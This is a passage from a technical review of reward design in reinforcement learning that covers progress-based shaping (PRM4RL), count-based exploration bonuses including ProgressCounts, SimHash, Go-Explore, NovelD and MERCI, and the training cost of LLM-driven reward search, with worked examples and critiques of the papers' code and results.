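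The same paper compares shaping with adding a learned score directly to the success reward, which is how the earlier method RL-VLM-F works in this test. On five simulated tasks with a real vision-language model, adding the score directly interfered with learning on three. Shaping led to faster learning than the success reward alone on all five, although the model's choices were right only 55% to 75% of the time. These results support the theorem's practical value when progress estimates contain errors.

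### PRM4RL

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, applied potential-based shaping to progress functions that a language model writes as code. Their method, PRM4RL, makes one request to GPT-4o for each task. The answer contains three pieces of Python:

- a list of subtasks, each a verb and a noun, such as "grasp object"
- a function Ψ(s) that returns the position of the current subtask in the list, counting from 0
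- a progress function Φ(s) that adds this position to the progress within the current subtask, which should run from 0 to 1.

If the subgoals are "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object", a robot that has carried the object halfway to the goal should have a progress of 2.5. Ng and colleagues had already built a potential from the number of subgoals reached, for a grid world where the agent had to collect flags in order. In PRM4RL, the language model finds the subgoals and writes the code that recognises them.

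The agent's reward is

$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \mathbb{1}[\text{success}] \cdot r_{\text{bonus}}$$

The policy also receives the description of its current subtask, which a sentence encoder converts into a list of numbers. Ψ identifies the subtask from the state, so GPT-4o does not have to run during training.

As with ProgressCounts, people supply a short description of the task and a description of the environment in code. However, the prompt contains more guidance. It suggests typical subtasks and gives rules for recognising when they are complete, such as treating an object as grasped once it is above its starting height.

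#### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten tasks from Meta-World and five from ManiSkill, two benchmarks for simulated robot arms. The tasks include pressing a button, sweeping a puck into a hole and standing a peg upright. The researchers trained five policies for each method, using PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm. They compared three alternatives:

- **The reference reward** that comes with each environment.
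- **Text2Reward.** The researchers reused its published rewards for seven tasks and generated new ones for the rest.
- **ELLM**, in which a language model proposes goals for the agent. The researchers had to adapt it to robot arms, so their version received PRM4RL's subtasks and a reward for completing each one.

PRM4RL learned faster and reached higher success rates than the alternatives on nearly all the tasks. The gaps were largest in picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, where PRM4RL reached nearly 100% success and the alternatives stayed below 15%.

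Three further experiments on Meta-World removed parts of the method. A policy given the subtask descriptions but trained on the reference reward usually did about as well as one trained on the reference reward alone. Without the subtask descriptions, the policy learned more slowly but still better than with Text2Reward. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the shaped reward.

In the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the agent's raw progress as its reward at every step. The success rate rose and then fell, while the reward per episode kept climbing. The agent had learned to collect more reward without completing the task, as in the hovering example.

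These comparisons show that PRM4RL's reward works better than several other dense rewards. They do not show how much of its success comes from the progress function, because they do not include training on the success bonus alone, the reward that remains when the shaping term is removed.

Zhang and colleagues also do not run ProgressCounts, though they cite it as evidence that language models have difficulty writing a reward for a whole complex task. Sarukkai and colleagues tested ProgressCounts on Bi-DexHands and MiniGrid, so the two papers' published results have no tasks in common. The results therefore cannot settle whether shaping or counting makes better use of a progress function.

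#### What the proofs add

Zhang and colleagues support their method with two theorems. One is that shaping preserves the optimal policies, which they state without requiring the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. In their SAC settings, an episode lasts 500 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, so less than 1% of the final potential would remain after discounting. The omission would matter more if episodes ended early.

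The other theorem, which Zhang and colleagues call "Convergence Efficiency", is Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial estimates. They present it as an explanation of why PRM4RL learns quickly. But the equivalence holds for bad potentials as well as good ones, and Wiewiora used it to warn that a poorly chosen potential could slow learning, so the evidence for PRM4RL's speed comes from its experiments.

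Its PPO settings also make the problem of small improvements worse. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that has completed two subtasks receives a positive shaping reward only if it completes more than half a subtask in a single step.

#### Errors in a generated function

Zhang and colleagues print one of GPT-4o's answers in full, for a task in which the robot picks up an object and carries it to a goal. The code contains several mistakes. To measure progress towards the object, it should divide the hand's current distance from the object by its initial distance. Instead it calculates both distances from the hand's current position, so the ratio stays at 1 until the object moves. While the robot is grasping the object, the code measures the hand's height instead of the object's.

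The following table applies the printed code to an invented example in which the goal is 0.3 metres from the object's starting point.

| Situation | Progress the prompt asks for | Progress the code returns |
|---|---|---|
| Hand halfway to an object that is still far away | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty hand 0.25 metres above the object | Near 1 | 1.5 |
| Object lifted, 0.02 metres from its start and 0.28 from the goal | 2.07 | −11 |
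| Object 0.2 metres from its start and 0.1 from the goal | 2.67 | 2.5 |
| Object at the goal | 4 | 1 |

The −11 arises because the code divides the remaining distance by the distance the object has already moved, which is tiny just after the robot lifts it. The final drop to 1 happens because the code for the last subtask doesn't count the earlier ones.

If an agent received this progress as a reward at every step, it would earn about 2.7 per step for holding the object just short of the goal, but only 1, plus any bonus, for reaching it. Such a function would explain why raw progress led to rising rewards and falling success, although the paper does not trace the problem to particular code.

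Even this function would leave the best policy unchanged if it were used as a shaping potential and set to zero at the end of each episode. The agent would still lose about 12 in reward when it first lifted the object. It could recover this by carrying the object towards the goal, but also by putting it down again. An agent that had not yet discovered that carrying the object is worthwhile might learn to leave it on the table. The printed code is only an example of GPT-4o's output, so the policies may have been trained with better functions.

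### Estimating progress from images

Progress functions written in code need exact positions and angles, which a real robot often lacks. Several recent methods therefore estimate progress from images while the policy trains, whereas RDA judges images only after training. *SOLE-R1* (2026) includes a prompt for GPT-5 to estimate the percentage completed from two successive images of a robot and GPT-5's previous estimate. Other models learn from recorded demonstrations. The model in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, learns on the assumption that progress increases with time, which is wrong when a robot stalls or drops something. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared five image-based progress models on 75 simulated tasks. Policies trained with them succeeded in 4.4% to 11.8% of attempts on average, and only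 one model did better than a reward for success alone, which averaged 8.8%. The average rose to 49.0% when a vision-language model only checked whether each step was complete and generated code supplied the rewards within the step. Part of that advantage comes from the code, which could read the simulator's state and went through up to five rounds of repair on difficult tasks. The low scores of the five progress models are still strong evidence that current image-based estimates are too unreliable to train a policy from scratch.

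## Rewards from counting visits to progress levels

ProgressCounts divides progress on a task into levels, counts how often the agent has visited each level, and gives a larger reward for levels with fewer visits, regardless of how advanced the level is. Sarukkai and colleagues took this way of rewarding unfamiliar states from research that long predates language models that write code.

### The origin of count-based bonuses

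A count-based bonus gives an agent rewards to learn from before its first success. It follows the principle of *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which means the agent treats an action as promising until it has tried that action often enough to judge it.

According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the first algorithm to use such a bonus with many states was probably Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ in 1990. Its bonus depended on how recently the agent had visited a state. Later methods counted the visits instead. The simplest case is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. A well-known rule, UCB1, plays the machine a with the highest value of

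$$\hat{Q}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n(a)}}$$

Here Q̂(a) is the average payout of machine a so far, n(a) is the number of times it has been played, and t is the total number of plays across all machines. Suppose that after 1,000 plays, machine A has averaged 0.50 over 900 plays and machine B has averaged 0.40 over 100. The rule gives A a value of 0.62 and B a value of 0.77, so it plays B, whose average is less certain.

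In 2008, Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published a version for tasks with many states, called MBIE-EB. The agent estimates the rewards and rules of its environment from experience, and adds a bonus to the estimated reward for taking action a in state s:

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

#### Why the square root

The square root comes from the error in an average. Suppose an agent has taken the same action in the same state n times and received the independent rewards X₁ to Xₙ, each with variance σ². The variance of their average is

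$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\right) = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The standard deviation of the average, which measures its typical error, is therefore σ/√n. If an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, σ is 0.5, so the average is typically off by 0.05 after 100 tries and by 0.005 after 10,000. A bonus of β/√n shrinks at the same rate as this error, so it can keep making up for how much the agent may have underestimated the action.

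The constant β has a similar explanation. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) gives the constant from Strehl and Littman's theorem:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|m/\delta)}{2}}$$

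This is the same expression with a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and a larger logarithm. The factor is the largest possible return when no single reward exceeds 1. The logarithm includes the number of states |𝒮|, the number of actions |𝒜| and a constant m so that the bound holds for every state and action at once.

#### The bonus that Kolter and Ng proposed

Sarukkai and colleagues credit the square-root bonus to a different paper, but *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) attributes it to Strehl and Littman. Kolter and Ng's own bonus is β/(1 + n), where n is the number of visits. With β = 1, the square-root bonus falls from 0.1 after 100 visits to 0.01 after 10,000, while Kolter and Ng's falls from about 0.01 to about 0.0001.

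The difference affects whether an agent can get stuck on the worse option. Suppose one machine gives a reward of 1 half the time and another always gives 0.499. After 10,000 plays, the random machine's average could easily be 0.495. A bonus of 0.01 raises it above 0.499, so the agent keeps playing and the average recovers. With a bonus of 0.0001, the agent switches to the fixed machine and never corrects its mistake, because it gathers no more evidence about the random one.

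Kolter and Ng used a pair of machines like this to prove that for any bonus falling faster than 1/√n, there is a task on which the agent has more than a 15% chance of acting suboptimally for an unlimited number of steps. They still preferred their own bonus because it comes close to the behaviour of an ideal Bayesian agent, which explores only when the information is likely to be useful within a limited time.

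Neither paper's guarantee carries over to a robot hand trained with PPO. MBIE-EB computes the best policy for its whole estimated environment before each action, so a bonus in one state immediately affects decisions in distant states. PPO learns only from bonuses the agent has already collected. MBIE-EB's step bound also grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ), a factor of about 244 million at the discount factor of 0.96 used for Bi-DexHands. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (2018) describes how later methods kept the form of the bonus but tuned β by hand for each task.

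### Why large state spaces need bins

Most of the 428 numbers in a Swing Cup state vary continuously, so even in 100 million steps, an agent will almost never see the same state twice. Nearly every state then has a count of one and earns the same bonus, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. The remedy is to group similar states into bins and count visits to each bin.

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, did this with SimHash, a general-purpose method that does not need to know what the numbers mean. It turns a state s into a code of k signs:

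$$\phi(s) = \mathrm{sgn}\big(A\,g(s)\big) \in \{-1, 1\}^k$$

The optional function g prepares the state, for example by simplifying an image, and A is a matrix of random numbers with k rows. Each row defines a plane through the origin, and the matching sign shows which side of it the state lies on. States in similar directions from the origin tend to get the same code, and the agent receives a bonus of β/√n for a code it has met n times.

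Longer codes make smaller bins. Two states 1 degree apart in angle have a 91% chance of sharing a 16-sign code, but only a 24% chance of sharing a 256-sign code. On the Atari game Frostbite, Tang and colleagues got an average score of 3,326 with 16 signs, 4,683 with 256 and 1,117 with 512, compared with 2,869 without a bonus. The longest codes distinguished trivial details of the image, so nearly every state looked new.

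Bins also need to separate states by features that are relevant to progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent must cross many rooms to find rewards, the researchers wrote their own bins from the agent's position, the room number and a few other values, and the average score was 5,661. When they added the positions of enemies, the score fell to 1,672, because the agent could collect bonuses by staying at a distance while the enemies moved. Using random values instead of the enemy positions lowered the score less, to 3,112.

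The size of the bonus matters too. In a separate test on Frostbite, a β of 0.2 raised the score from 397 to 7,849, but a β of 1.6 lowered it to 374. Tang and colleagues concluded that large bonuses overwhelm the true reward.

#### Go-Explore

Exploration bonuses may fail even with good bins. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that an agent may leave a promising area after using up the bonuses nearby, and then have no rewards to lead it back. They also argue that even if the agent tries to return, the random actions it takes to explore may throw it off course.

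Go-Explore keeps an archive of bins with the best route found to each one. It chooses a bin, restores the simulator to a saved state there, and takes random actions from that point. It adds new bins and better routes to the archive. Once it has found a successful route, a second phase trains a policy to imitate it reliably.

Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The robot received a reward only for success. Go-Explore binned states by which half-metre cube the gripper was in, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and the positions of any doors and latches. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful routes to every shelf, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

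The researchers also trained an agent with a count-based bonus on the same bins. It found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used, because it never learned to grasp reliably. Sarukkai and colleagues cite Go-Explore in support of counting and describe it as a combination of count-based rewards and simulator resets, but its search in this experiment took random actions rather than learning from a count-based reward. The experiment is evidence that well-chosen bins help a search, but not that a bonus on those bins is enough to train a robot.

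### How ProgressCounts assigns a level

The human-written bins for Montezuma's Revenge and the robot arm relied on knowledge of the task. ProgressCounts gets that knowledge from the progress function, and a fixed rule converts the function's quantities and direction flags into a bin number. Sarukkai and colleagues print their code for Bi-DexHands, condensed here with new names and without a special case for negative values:

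```python
def get_bin(values, should_rise):
    total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(values):
        if should_rise[i]:
            scaled = max(x - starting_min[i], 0)
        else:
            scaled = max(starting_max[i] - x, 0) / starting_max[i]

        levels = 1020 if i == len(values) - 1 else 20
        total += int(scaled * levels) % 10000
    return total
```

The first time the code runs, it stores the largest value of each quantity that should fall and the smallest value of each that should rise. It never updates these limits. In Swing Cup, both quantities should fall: the average distance from the hands to the handles, and the angle between the cup and its target. Suppose their stored maximums are 0.40 metres and 3.0 radians. The rule then gives these results:

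| Situation | Distance | Angle | Distance levels | Angle levels | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands close, cup not turned | 0.10 | 3.0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Hands close, cup half turned | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15 | 510 | 525 |
| Hands farther away, cup turned slightly more | 0.30 | 1.47 | 5 | 520 | 525 |

In the third row, the hands have closed three quarters of the distance, which gives 0.75 × 20 = 15. The cup has turned halfway, which gives 0.5 × 1,020 = 510. The sum, 525, is the bin number.

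The bonus is proportional to 1/√c, where c is the number of visits to the bin. Before scaling, bin 525 pays 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. The agent receives this bonus on top of the reward for success:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{success}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{c(\text{bin})}}$$

The last two rows of the table share a bin because the rule adds the levels together. The hands are in very different positions in these two states, but a visit to one lowers the bonus for the other. Closing the full distance to the handles adds 20 levels, the same as turning the cup by about 3.4 degrees. While the cup is at its starting angle, these 20 levels are distinct and can guide the hands towards the handles. Once the cup is turning, the count gives little information about whether the hands are holding it.

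Sarukkai and colleagues gave the last subtask more levels to encourage exploration near the goal. This works because visits spread over more levels yield more reward. A hundred visits to one level yield 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100 ≈ 18.6, while one visit to each of a hundred levels yields 100. The split between 20 and about 1,000 levels is therefore a kind of weight, but people set it once for the whole benchmark.

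The printed code differs slightly from the description in the paper, which gives the last of two subtasks 1,000 levels instead of 1,020. More importantly, the code scales only the quantities that should fall, so the levels for a rising quantity still depend on its units. If a drawer should open by 0.39 metres, the rule produces about 400 levels. If the same function measured centimetres, the number would reach 10,000 and restart from zero several times, so different stages of opening would share bins.

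### Why a rough estimate can be enough

When a progress function is used directly as the reward, an error in its values can give the agent a lasting reason to stop before the goal. With counting, the value only determines which bin a state falls into, and the bonus depends on how often the agent has visited that bin. Renumbering the bins at random would therefore not change the bonuses.

Counting visits also weakens the incentive to hover near the goal, because repeated visits to a level make it less rewarding than levels the agent has not yet reached. The language model therefore needs to find quantities that distinguish useful states, but it does not need to estimate the value of each state accurately.

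The rule puts any state worse than the stored limit in the lowest level, so moving the hands farther from the handles opens up no new levels. This gives the exploration a direction, but only if the language model sets the direction flag correctly. If it marked the distance to the handles as a value that should increase, every position closer than the starting minimum would fall into the same level, and the agent would earn no distinct bonuses for getting closer.

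Sarukkai and colleagues hypothesize that counting tolerates imperfect bins. Their printed function for Door Close Outward measures only the distance between an object and its goal, although the task description advises catching the door handle first. Policies trained with counts still succeeded in 90% of attempts, which gives the hypothesis some support. However, a policy trained with progress as a direct reward reached 100% on the same task, so the rough estimate was good enough for both methods.

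### Whether the bonus fades

An appealing argument for counting is that the bonus disappears as the agent explores, leaving only the reward for success. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) call this property *asymptotic consistency* in *NovelD* and point out that if a bonus never disappears, the final policy may not maximise the task reward.

The unscaled bonus in ProgressCounts fades as visits accumulate. If an agent spread 100 million steps evenly over about 1,000 levels, it would visit each level about 100,000 times, and the bonus would fall to about 0.003. But in their Bi-DexHands experiments, Sarukkai and colleagues normalised the bonuses to a mean of 0.001 and multiplied the success reward by 0.05. They do not say whether they set the bonus scale once or recalculated it during training.

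If the mean used to scale the bonuses was recalculated during training, the average scaled bonus never fell. Suppose a common level has a million visits and a rare one has 10,000. Their unscaled bonuses are 0.001 and 0.01. After 100 times as many visits to both, the bonuses are 0.0001 and 0.001, so the rare level's bonus is still ten times as large. Dividing by the current mean gives the same scaled bonuses as before. The agent would keep favoring rare levels until the visits evened out, which might never happen if some levels were hard to reach.

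The remaining bonus could be small enough to do little harm. With a discount factor of 0.96, receiving 0.001 at every step forever is worth 0.001 / (1 − 0.96) = 0.025, half the reward of 0.05 for a single success. A bonus that is the same in every state favours no state over another, although it can discourage the agent from finishing if success ends the episode. Potential-based shaping guarantees that added rewards leave the best policies unchanged. ProgressCounts lacks this guarantee, so evidence that its bonus is harmless has to come from the trained policies.

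### Testing the two parts separately

To test whether ProgressCounts needs both progress functions and counting, Sarukkai and colleagues removed each in turn. One version used the sum of the progress values directly as the reward. The other kept the count-based bonus but replaced the progress levels with SimHash bins. The table shows the success rates on six tasks and the average over all 20:

| Task | Counts with progress levels | Progress as reward | Counts with SimHash |
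|---|---|---|---|
| Swing Cup | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Catch Underarm | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Door Open Outward | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Bottle Cap | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Pour Water | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pen | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| **Average of all 20 tasks** | **0.59** | **0.45** | **0.34** |

The results for ProgressCounts average five training runs, but each result for the other versions comes from one. (For Pour Water, another table in the paper gives 0.99 instead of 0.83. Only the higher figure produces the average of 0.59.)

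Door Open Outward, Bottle Cap and Pour Water account for nearly 90% of the gap between counting progress and using it directly as a reward. On the first two, SimHash matched ProgressCounts, so counting helped but the progress function made no visible difference. On Catch Underarm, SimHash failed and using progress directly as a reward worked slightly better than counting it, so the progress function mattered more than counting. Pour Water most clearly needed both.

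Taking the better of the two reduced versions for each task gives an average of 0.53. This average is biased upward because it uses the higher of two noisy results, but it suggests that the combination helps mainly by working on tasks where one part or the other fails. The comparison with direct rewards may also be biased in favour of counting, because it reused the best progress functions, presumably those that had worked best with counts. Sarukkai and colleagues did not test potential-based shaping with the same functions, so the experiment does not show whether counting is better than shaping.

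#### Changing the settings

ProgressCounts uses the same bonus weight and number of levels for all 20 tasks. Sarukkai and colleagues varied both on three tasks, with five training runs for each setting:

| Setting | Swing Cup | Catch Underarm | Door Close Outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (weight 0.001, 1,000 levels) | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Weight 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Weight 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
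| 500 levels | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 levels | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Most of the differences are small, and the results for Door Close Outward varied considerably between runs even at the default settings. But on Catch Underarm, a smaller bonus nearly halved the success rate. Sarukkai and colleagues understate this drop by describing it as slightly lower performance. The method already worked well on all three tasks, so these tests tell us little about whether different settings would help on the tasks it failed to learn.

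The bonus may never fade, and at a weight of 0.01 a constant bonus would be worth 0.25 over time, five times a single success reward. The policies trained with that weight still succeeded in at least 80% of attempts, so on these tasks a large continuing bonus did not keep them from pursuing the goal.

### Two failures explained by the code

Sarukkai and colleagues also removed the helper library from the prompt. Success fell only from 0.97 to 0.90 on Swing Cup and from 0.90 to 0.86 on Door Close Outward, but it fell from 0.76 to zero on Catch Underarm, in which one hand throws an object to the other. With the library, GPT-4 Turbo had returned one quantity, the distance from the object to its goal. Without it, the model returned two:

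```python
return [object_to_goal_distance, object_speed], [False, False]
```

GPT-4 Turbo treated a low speed as a second stage, in which the hand catches the object softly. According to Sarukkai and colleagues, the failed function averages the speed with more relevant variables, but the printed code returns it as a separate subtask. The binning rule makes GPT-4 Turbo's error much worse because it gives the last subtask 1,020 levels. Speed now gets nearly all the levels, and distance gets only 20.

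If the object starts 0.5 metres from the goal, each level covers about half a millimetre with the original function, but a distance level covers 2.5 centimetres with the failed one, almost the whole 3-centimetre margin in the success test. The agent can then find far more levels by changing the object's speed than by throwing it closer to the goal. As with the moving enemies in Montezuma's Revenge, it gets a bonus for variety that has little to do with the task.

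In another test, the language model wrote the bins itself instead of leaving them to the fixed rule. This worked on Catch Underarm (0.76) and Door Close Outward (0.92), but success on Swing Cup fell from 0.97 to zero. The failed code made three checks, each worth 1 if true and 0 if false:

- The left hand is within 0.05 metres of its handle.
- The right hand is within 0.05 metres of its handle.
- The cup is within 0.1 radians of its target angle.

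It then multiplied the three results, each 0 or 1, and scaled the product to 1,000, so there were only two bins, 0 and 1,000. Every state stayed in bin 0 until both hands were on their handles and the cup was almost perfectly turned, to within about 6 degrees. Even a cup that passed the success test at 45 degrees would usually have stayed in bin 0.

The bonus was the same everywhere until the agent met all three conditions, so only the sparse reward could separate good attempts from bad ones. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the failure to wrong guesses about the range of each quantity. Wider thresholds would have helped, but code that multiplies pass-or-fail checks can never produce more than two bins. SimHash, which uses random planes, reached 0.94 on the same task, so even random planes gave the agent more useful levels than this code did.

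### Progress levels in MiniGrid

An ordinary count-based bonus can keep an agent in one area for a long time while other areas remain unexplored. NovelD, the method from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, addresses this by paying for moves from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. If ν(s) measures how unfamiliar state s is, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

$$\max\big(\nu(s') - \alpha\,\nu(s),\, 0\big) \times \mathbb{1}[\text{first visit to } s' \text{ in this episode}]$$

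Suppose ν is 1/√c and α is 0.5. Moving from a state with 10,000 visits to one with 100 gives a bonus of 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095, and moving back gives none. The restriction to first visits stops the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly by crossing back and forth.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus in a toy world with four corridors. An agent using ordinary counts visited the corridors about 66,000, 8,000, 23,000 and 13,000 times on average. An agent using NovelD with exact counts averaged between 25,000 and 29,000 visits to each corridor.

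In larger environments, NovelD uses random network distillation (RND) to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. RND trains one neural network to predict the output of another whose random weights never change. The prediction error is usually high for unfamiliar observations and falls as the agent sees more of them. Sarukkai and colleagues replaced RND with counts of visits to progress levels and tested both versions of NovelD on eight MiniGrid puzzles.

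The printed code here bins by the second stage's progress value only when the first stage's value is zero. If the agent must reach a key and then a ball, the bin depends on its distance to the key until it gets there, and then on its distance to the ball. This avoids the problem in Swing Cup, where different combinations of progress in two stages could share a bin.

The table shows how many environment steps, in millions, each version needed to reach an average reward of 0.75 over four runs. For the hardest puzzle, Obstructed Maze Full, the threshold was 0.5 because of limited computing resources.

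| Puzzle | Progress levels | RND | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Corridor S3R3 | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| Key Corridor S4R3 | 5 | 9 | 44% |
| Key Corridor S5R3 | 9 | 13 | 31% |
| Key Corridor S6R3 | 12 | 17 | 29% |
| Obstructed Maze 2Dlhb | 16 | 40 | 60% |
| Obstructed Maze 1Q | 10 | 28 | 64% |
| Obstructed Maze 2Q | 25 | 47 | 47% |
| Obstructed Maze Full | 29 | 72 | 60% |

Progress levels reduced the number of steps on every puzzle. Some of that advantage came from the hand-written helper library with path search, which RND does not have. The experiment shows that task knowledge improves the measure of novelty, but people supplied part of that knowledge.

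### Counting in language-model reasoning

Researchers have also used counts to train language models themselves. The policy is the language model, a state is the text it has written so far, and an action is the next token, a short piece of text. The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so these methods also need a way to group similar states. *CDE* (2025) applies SimHash to the model's internal representation of a question and answer.

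*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduced MERCI, a method that estimates counts without explicit bins. Each time the policy reaches a state, MERCI draws 20 random numbers, each either 1 or −1, like coin flips. It then trains a separate network to predict these numbers from the state. Since the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all the flips it has seen for that state.

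The variance calculation behind the square-root bonus explains why this works. A single flip has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so the average z of n flips satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[z^2] = \frac{1}{n}$$

After one visit, every prediction should be 1 or −1 and the average square is 1. After 100 visits, the predictions are typically around 0.1 in size and the average square is about 0.01. MERCI can therefore estimate 1/n directly from the network's output. The network also gives similar outputs for similar texts, so it can estimate a count for a text it has never seen.

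#### From counts to a training signal

MERCI scores a whole answer by averaging the estimates of 1/n over its text and then taking the square root. It takes the root last because the variances of independent errors add up, but their standard deviations do not. If each of 100 steps has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Adding the standard deviations of the steps would give 100 instead, which would make long answers look far more uncertain than they are.

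The method first filters the estimates. For maths problems, it keeps the 30% of tokens with the largest values in each answer, discards isolated ones, and removes content such as unnecessary computer code. It then compares the scores of eight answers to the same question and gives a bonus only to those that score above the average.

MERCI adds this bonus to the *advantage*, the number that sets how strongly training algorithms such as GRPO encourage or discourage an answer. It caps the bonus at half the size of the original advantage. An advantage of 1 for a correct answer can rise to at most 1.5, and an advantage of −1 for a wrong answer can rise to at most −0.5. An unusual wrong answer is therefore discouraged less, but never encouraged.

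The published formula implies that the cap has a drawback. If all eight answers are wrong, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so the cap, which is half the advantage, is also zero. MERCI can encourage variety on questions the model sometimes gets right, but it adds no bonus on questions where every answer fails, which is where the reward is sparsest.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also schedule the bonus's weight instead of relying on the counts to make the bonus fade. The weight rises for ten training steps and then falls, reaching a tenth of its maximum at step 200. Their GRPO runs on maths problems ended at step 120, when the weight was still about 44% of its maximum.

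#### Results

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on six sets of maths problems. They report the average share of correct answers and the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

| Training method | Average share of correct answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5% | 65.8% |
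| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| DAPO | 42.2% | 66.9% |
| DAPO with MERCI | 44.9% | 69.0% |

These gains are modest. For GRPO, the largest increase in problems solved at least once was from 50% to 60% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, which is a difference of only three of the 30 problems. MERCI also helped Llama-3.1-8B write database queries. With GRPO, it raised the success rate on databases unlike those in training from 74.7% to 78.0%, but with DAPO only from 76.8% to 77.3%.

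The choice of what to count also mattered here. When Zhang, Li and colleagues left out the filter for irrelevant content, average maths accuracy fell to 38.9%, below the result for GRPO without a bonus.

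## How much training the methods save

Sarukkai and colleagues report that ProgressCounts slightly outperforms Eureka on Bi-DexHands with a twentieth of the training runs, which is the main practical claim for the method. Checking it requires deciding which resources to count, because papers on reward search leave out different ones.

### What belongs in the count

Most of the computing time goes into training policies, so the environment step is a natural unit of cost. For one task, a search and the evaluation of its result take

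$$\text{total steps} = M \times N \times K \times T_{\text{search}} + E \times T_{\text{final}}$$

Each search has N rounds of K candidate rewards and trains one policy on each candidate for T_search steps. The researchers run the whole search M times and keep the best reward. They then train E policies on that reward, for T_final steps each, to measure how good it is.

One Eureka search has five rounds of 16 candidates each. At 100 million steps per candidate, the search takes 8 billion steps, or about three days on one graphics card running 30,000 steps per second. The actual total is somewhat lower, because a candidate whose code crashes uses almost no training steps.

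Papers often report only N × K, the number of candidates in one search. *MLREF* (2026), a method that reuses pieces of reward code, also includes restarts in its count. It runs its whole search three times and keeps the best reward, which takes 81 training runs in total, compared with 80 for Eureka. Each run in the search lasts 3,000 epochs, but each of the five final evaluation runs lasts 20,000, so the final runs make up 29% of all the training.

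A search can save compute by using short training runs if they rank the candidates in roughly the same order as full runs would. *Text2Touch* (2025), which uses language models to design rewards for a robot hand with touch sensors, relies on this similarity in ranking. Its full training takes 8 billion steps, which was too much compute to repeat for every candidate, so the search trained each one for 150 million steps. A full run has about 53 times as many steps as one of these short runs.

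Some training happens outside the main loop. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives its method the same 80 candidates as Eureka. But the method also needs a success threshold for each task, which is the average success rate of 16 generated rewards. Unless those 16 were reused from the first round, each task took 96 training runs instead of 80.

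A candidate reward function can also need more than one training run. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward terms and a separate optimiser to choose their weights, and the optimiser trains a policy for every setting it tries. The method saves runs by removing duplicate candidates first. Each term gets an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the share of the model's drafts that contain nearly the same term. A term that appears in 12 of 16 drafts scores 0.25, and one that appears in a single draft scores 0.94. According to the text, unusual rewards then get more tuning runs, but the pseudocode divides the number of runs by the uncertainty, which would give them fewer.

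In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the search for a reward function on grid-world puzzles uses up to three trial runs of 500 episodes each before a full run of 3,000. The total is at most 4,500 episodes, 50% more than training once on a reward that already exists.

### Four runs against eighty

ProgressCounts uses GPT-4 Turbo to write four progress functions, trains one policy on each for 100 million steps, and keeps the best. A Eureka search has 80 candidates, 20 times as many.

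However, Eureka's published scores probably took more than 80 runs. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches for every task. They explain in an appendix that one experiment averages the results of the five searches and all the others use the maximum. The scores that Sarukkai and colleagues compare against therefore seem to come from the best of 400 candidates per task.

Restarts can greatly raise the chance of finding a reward that works. If a single search had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. Ma and colleagues do not report how well a single search does on Bi-DexHands, but it would presumably score lower than the best of five.

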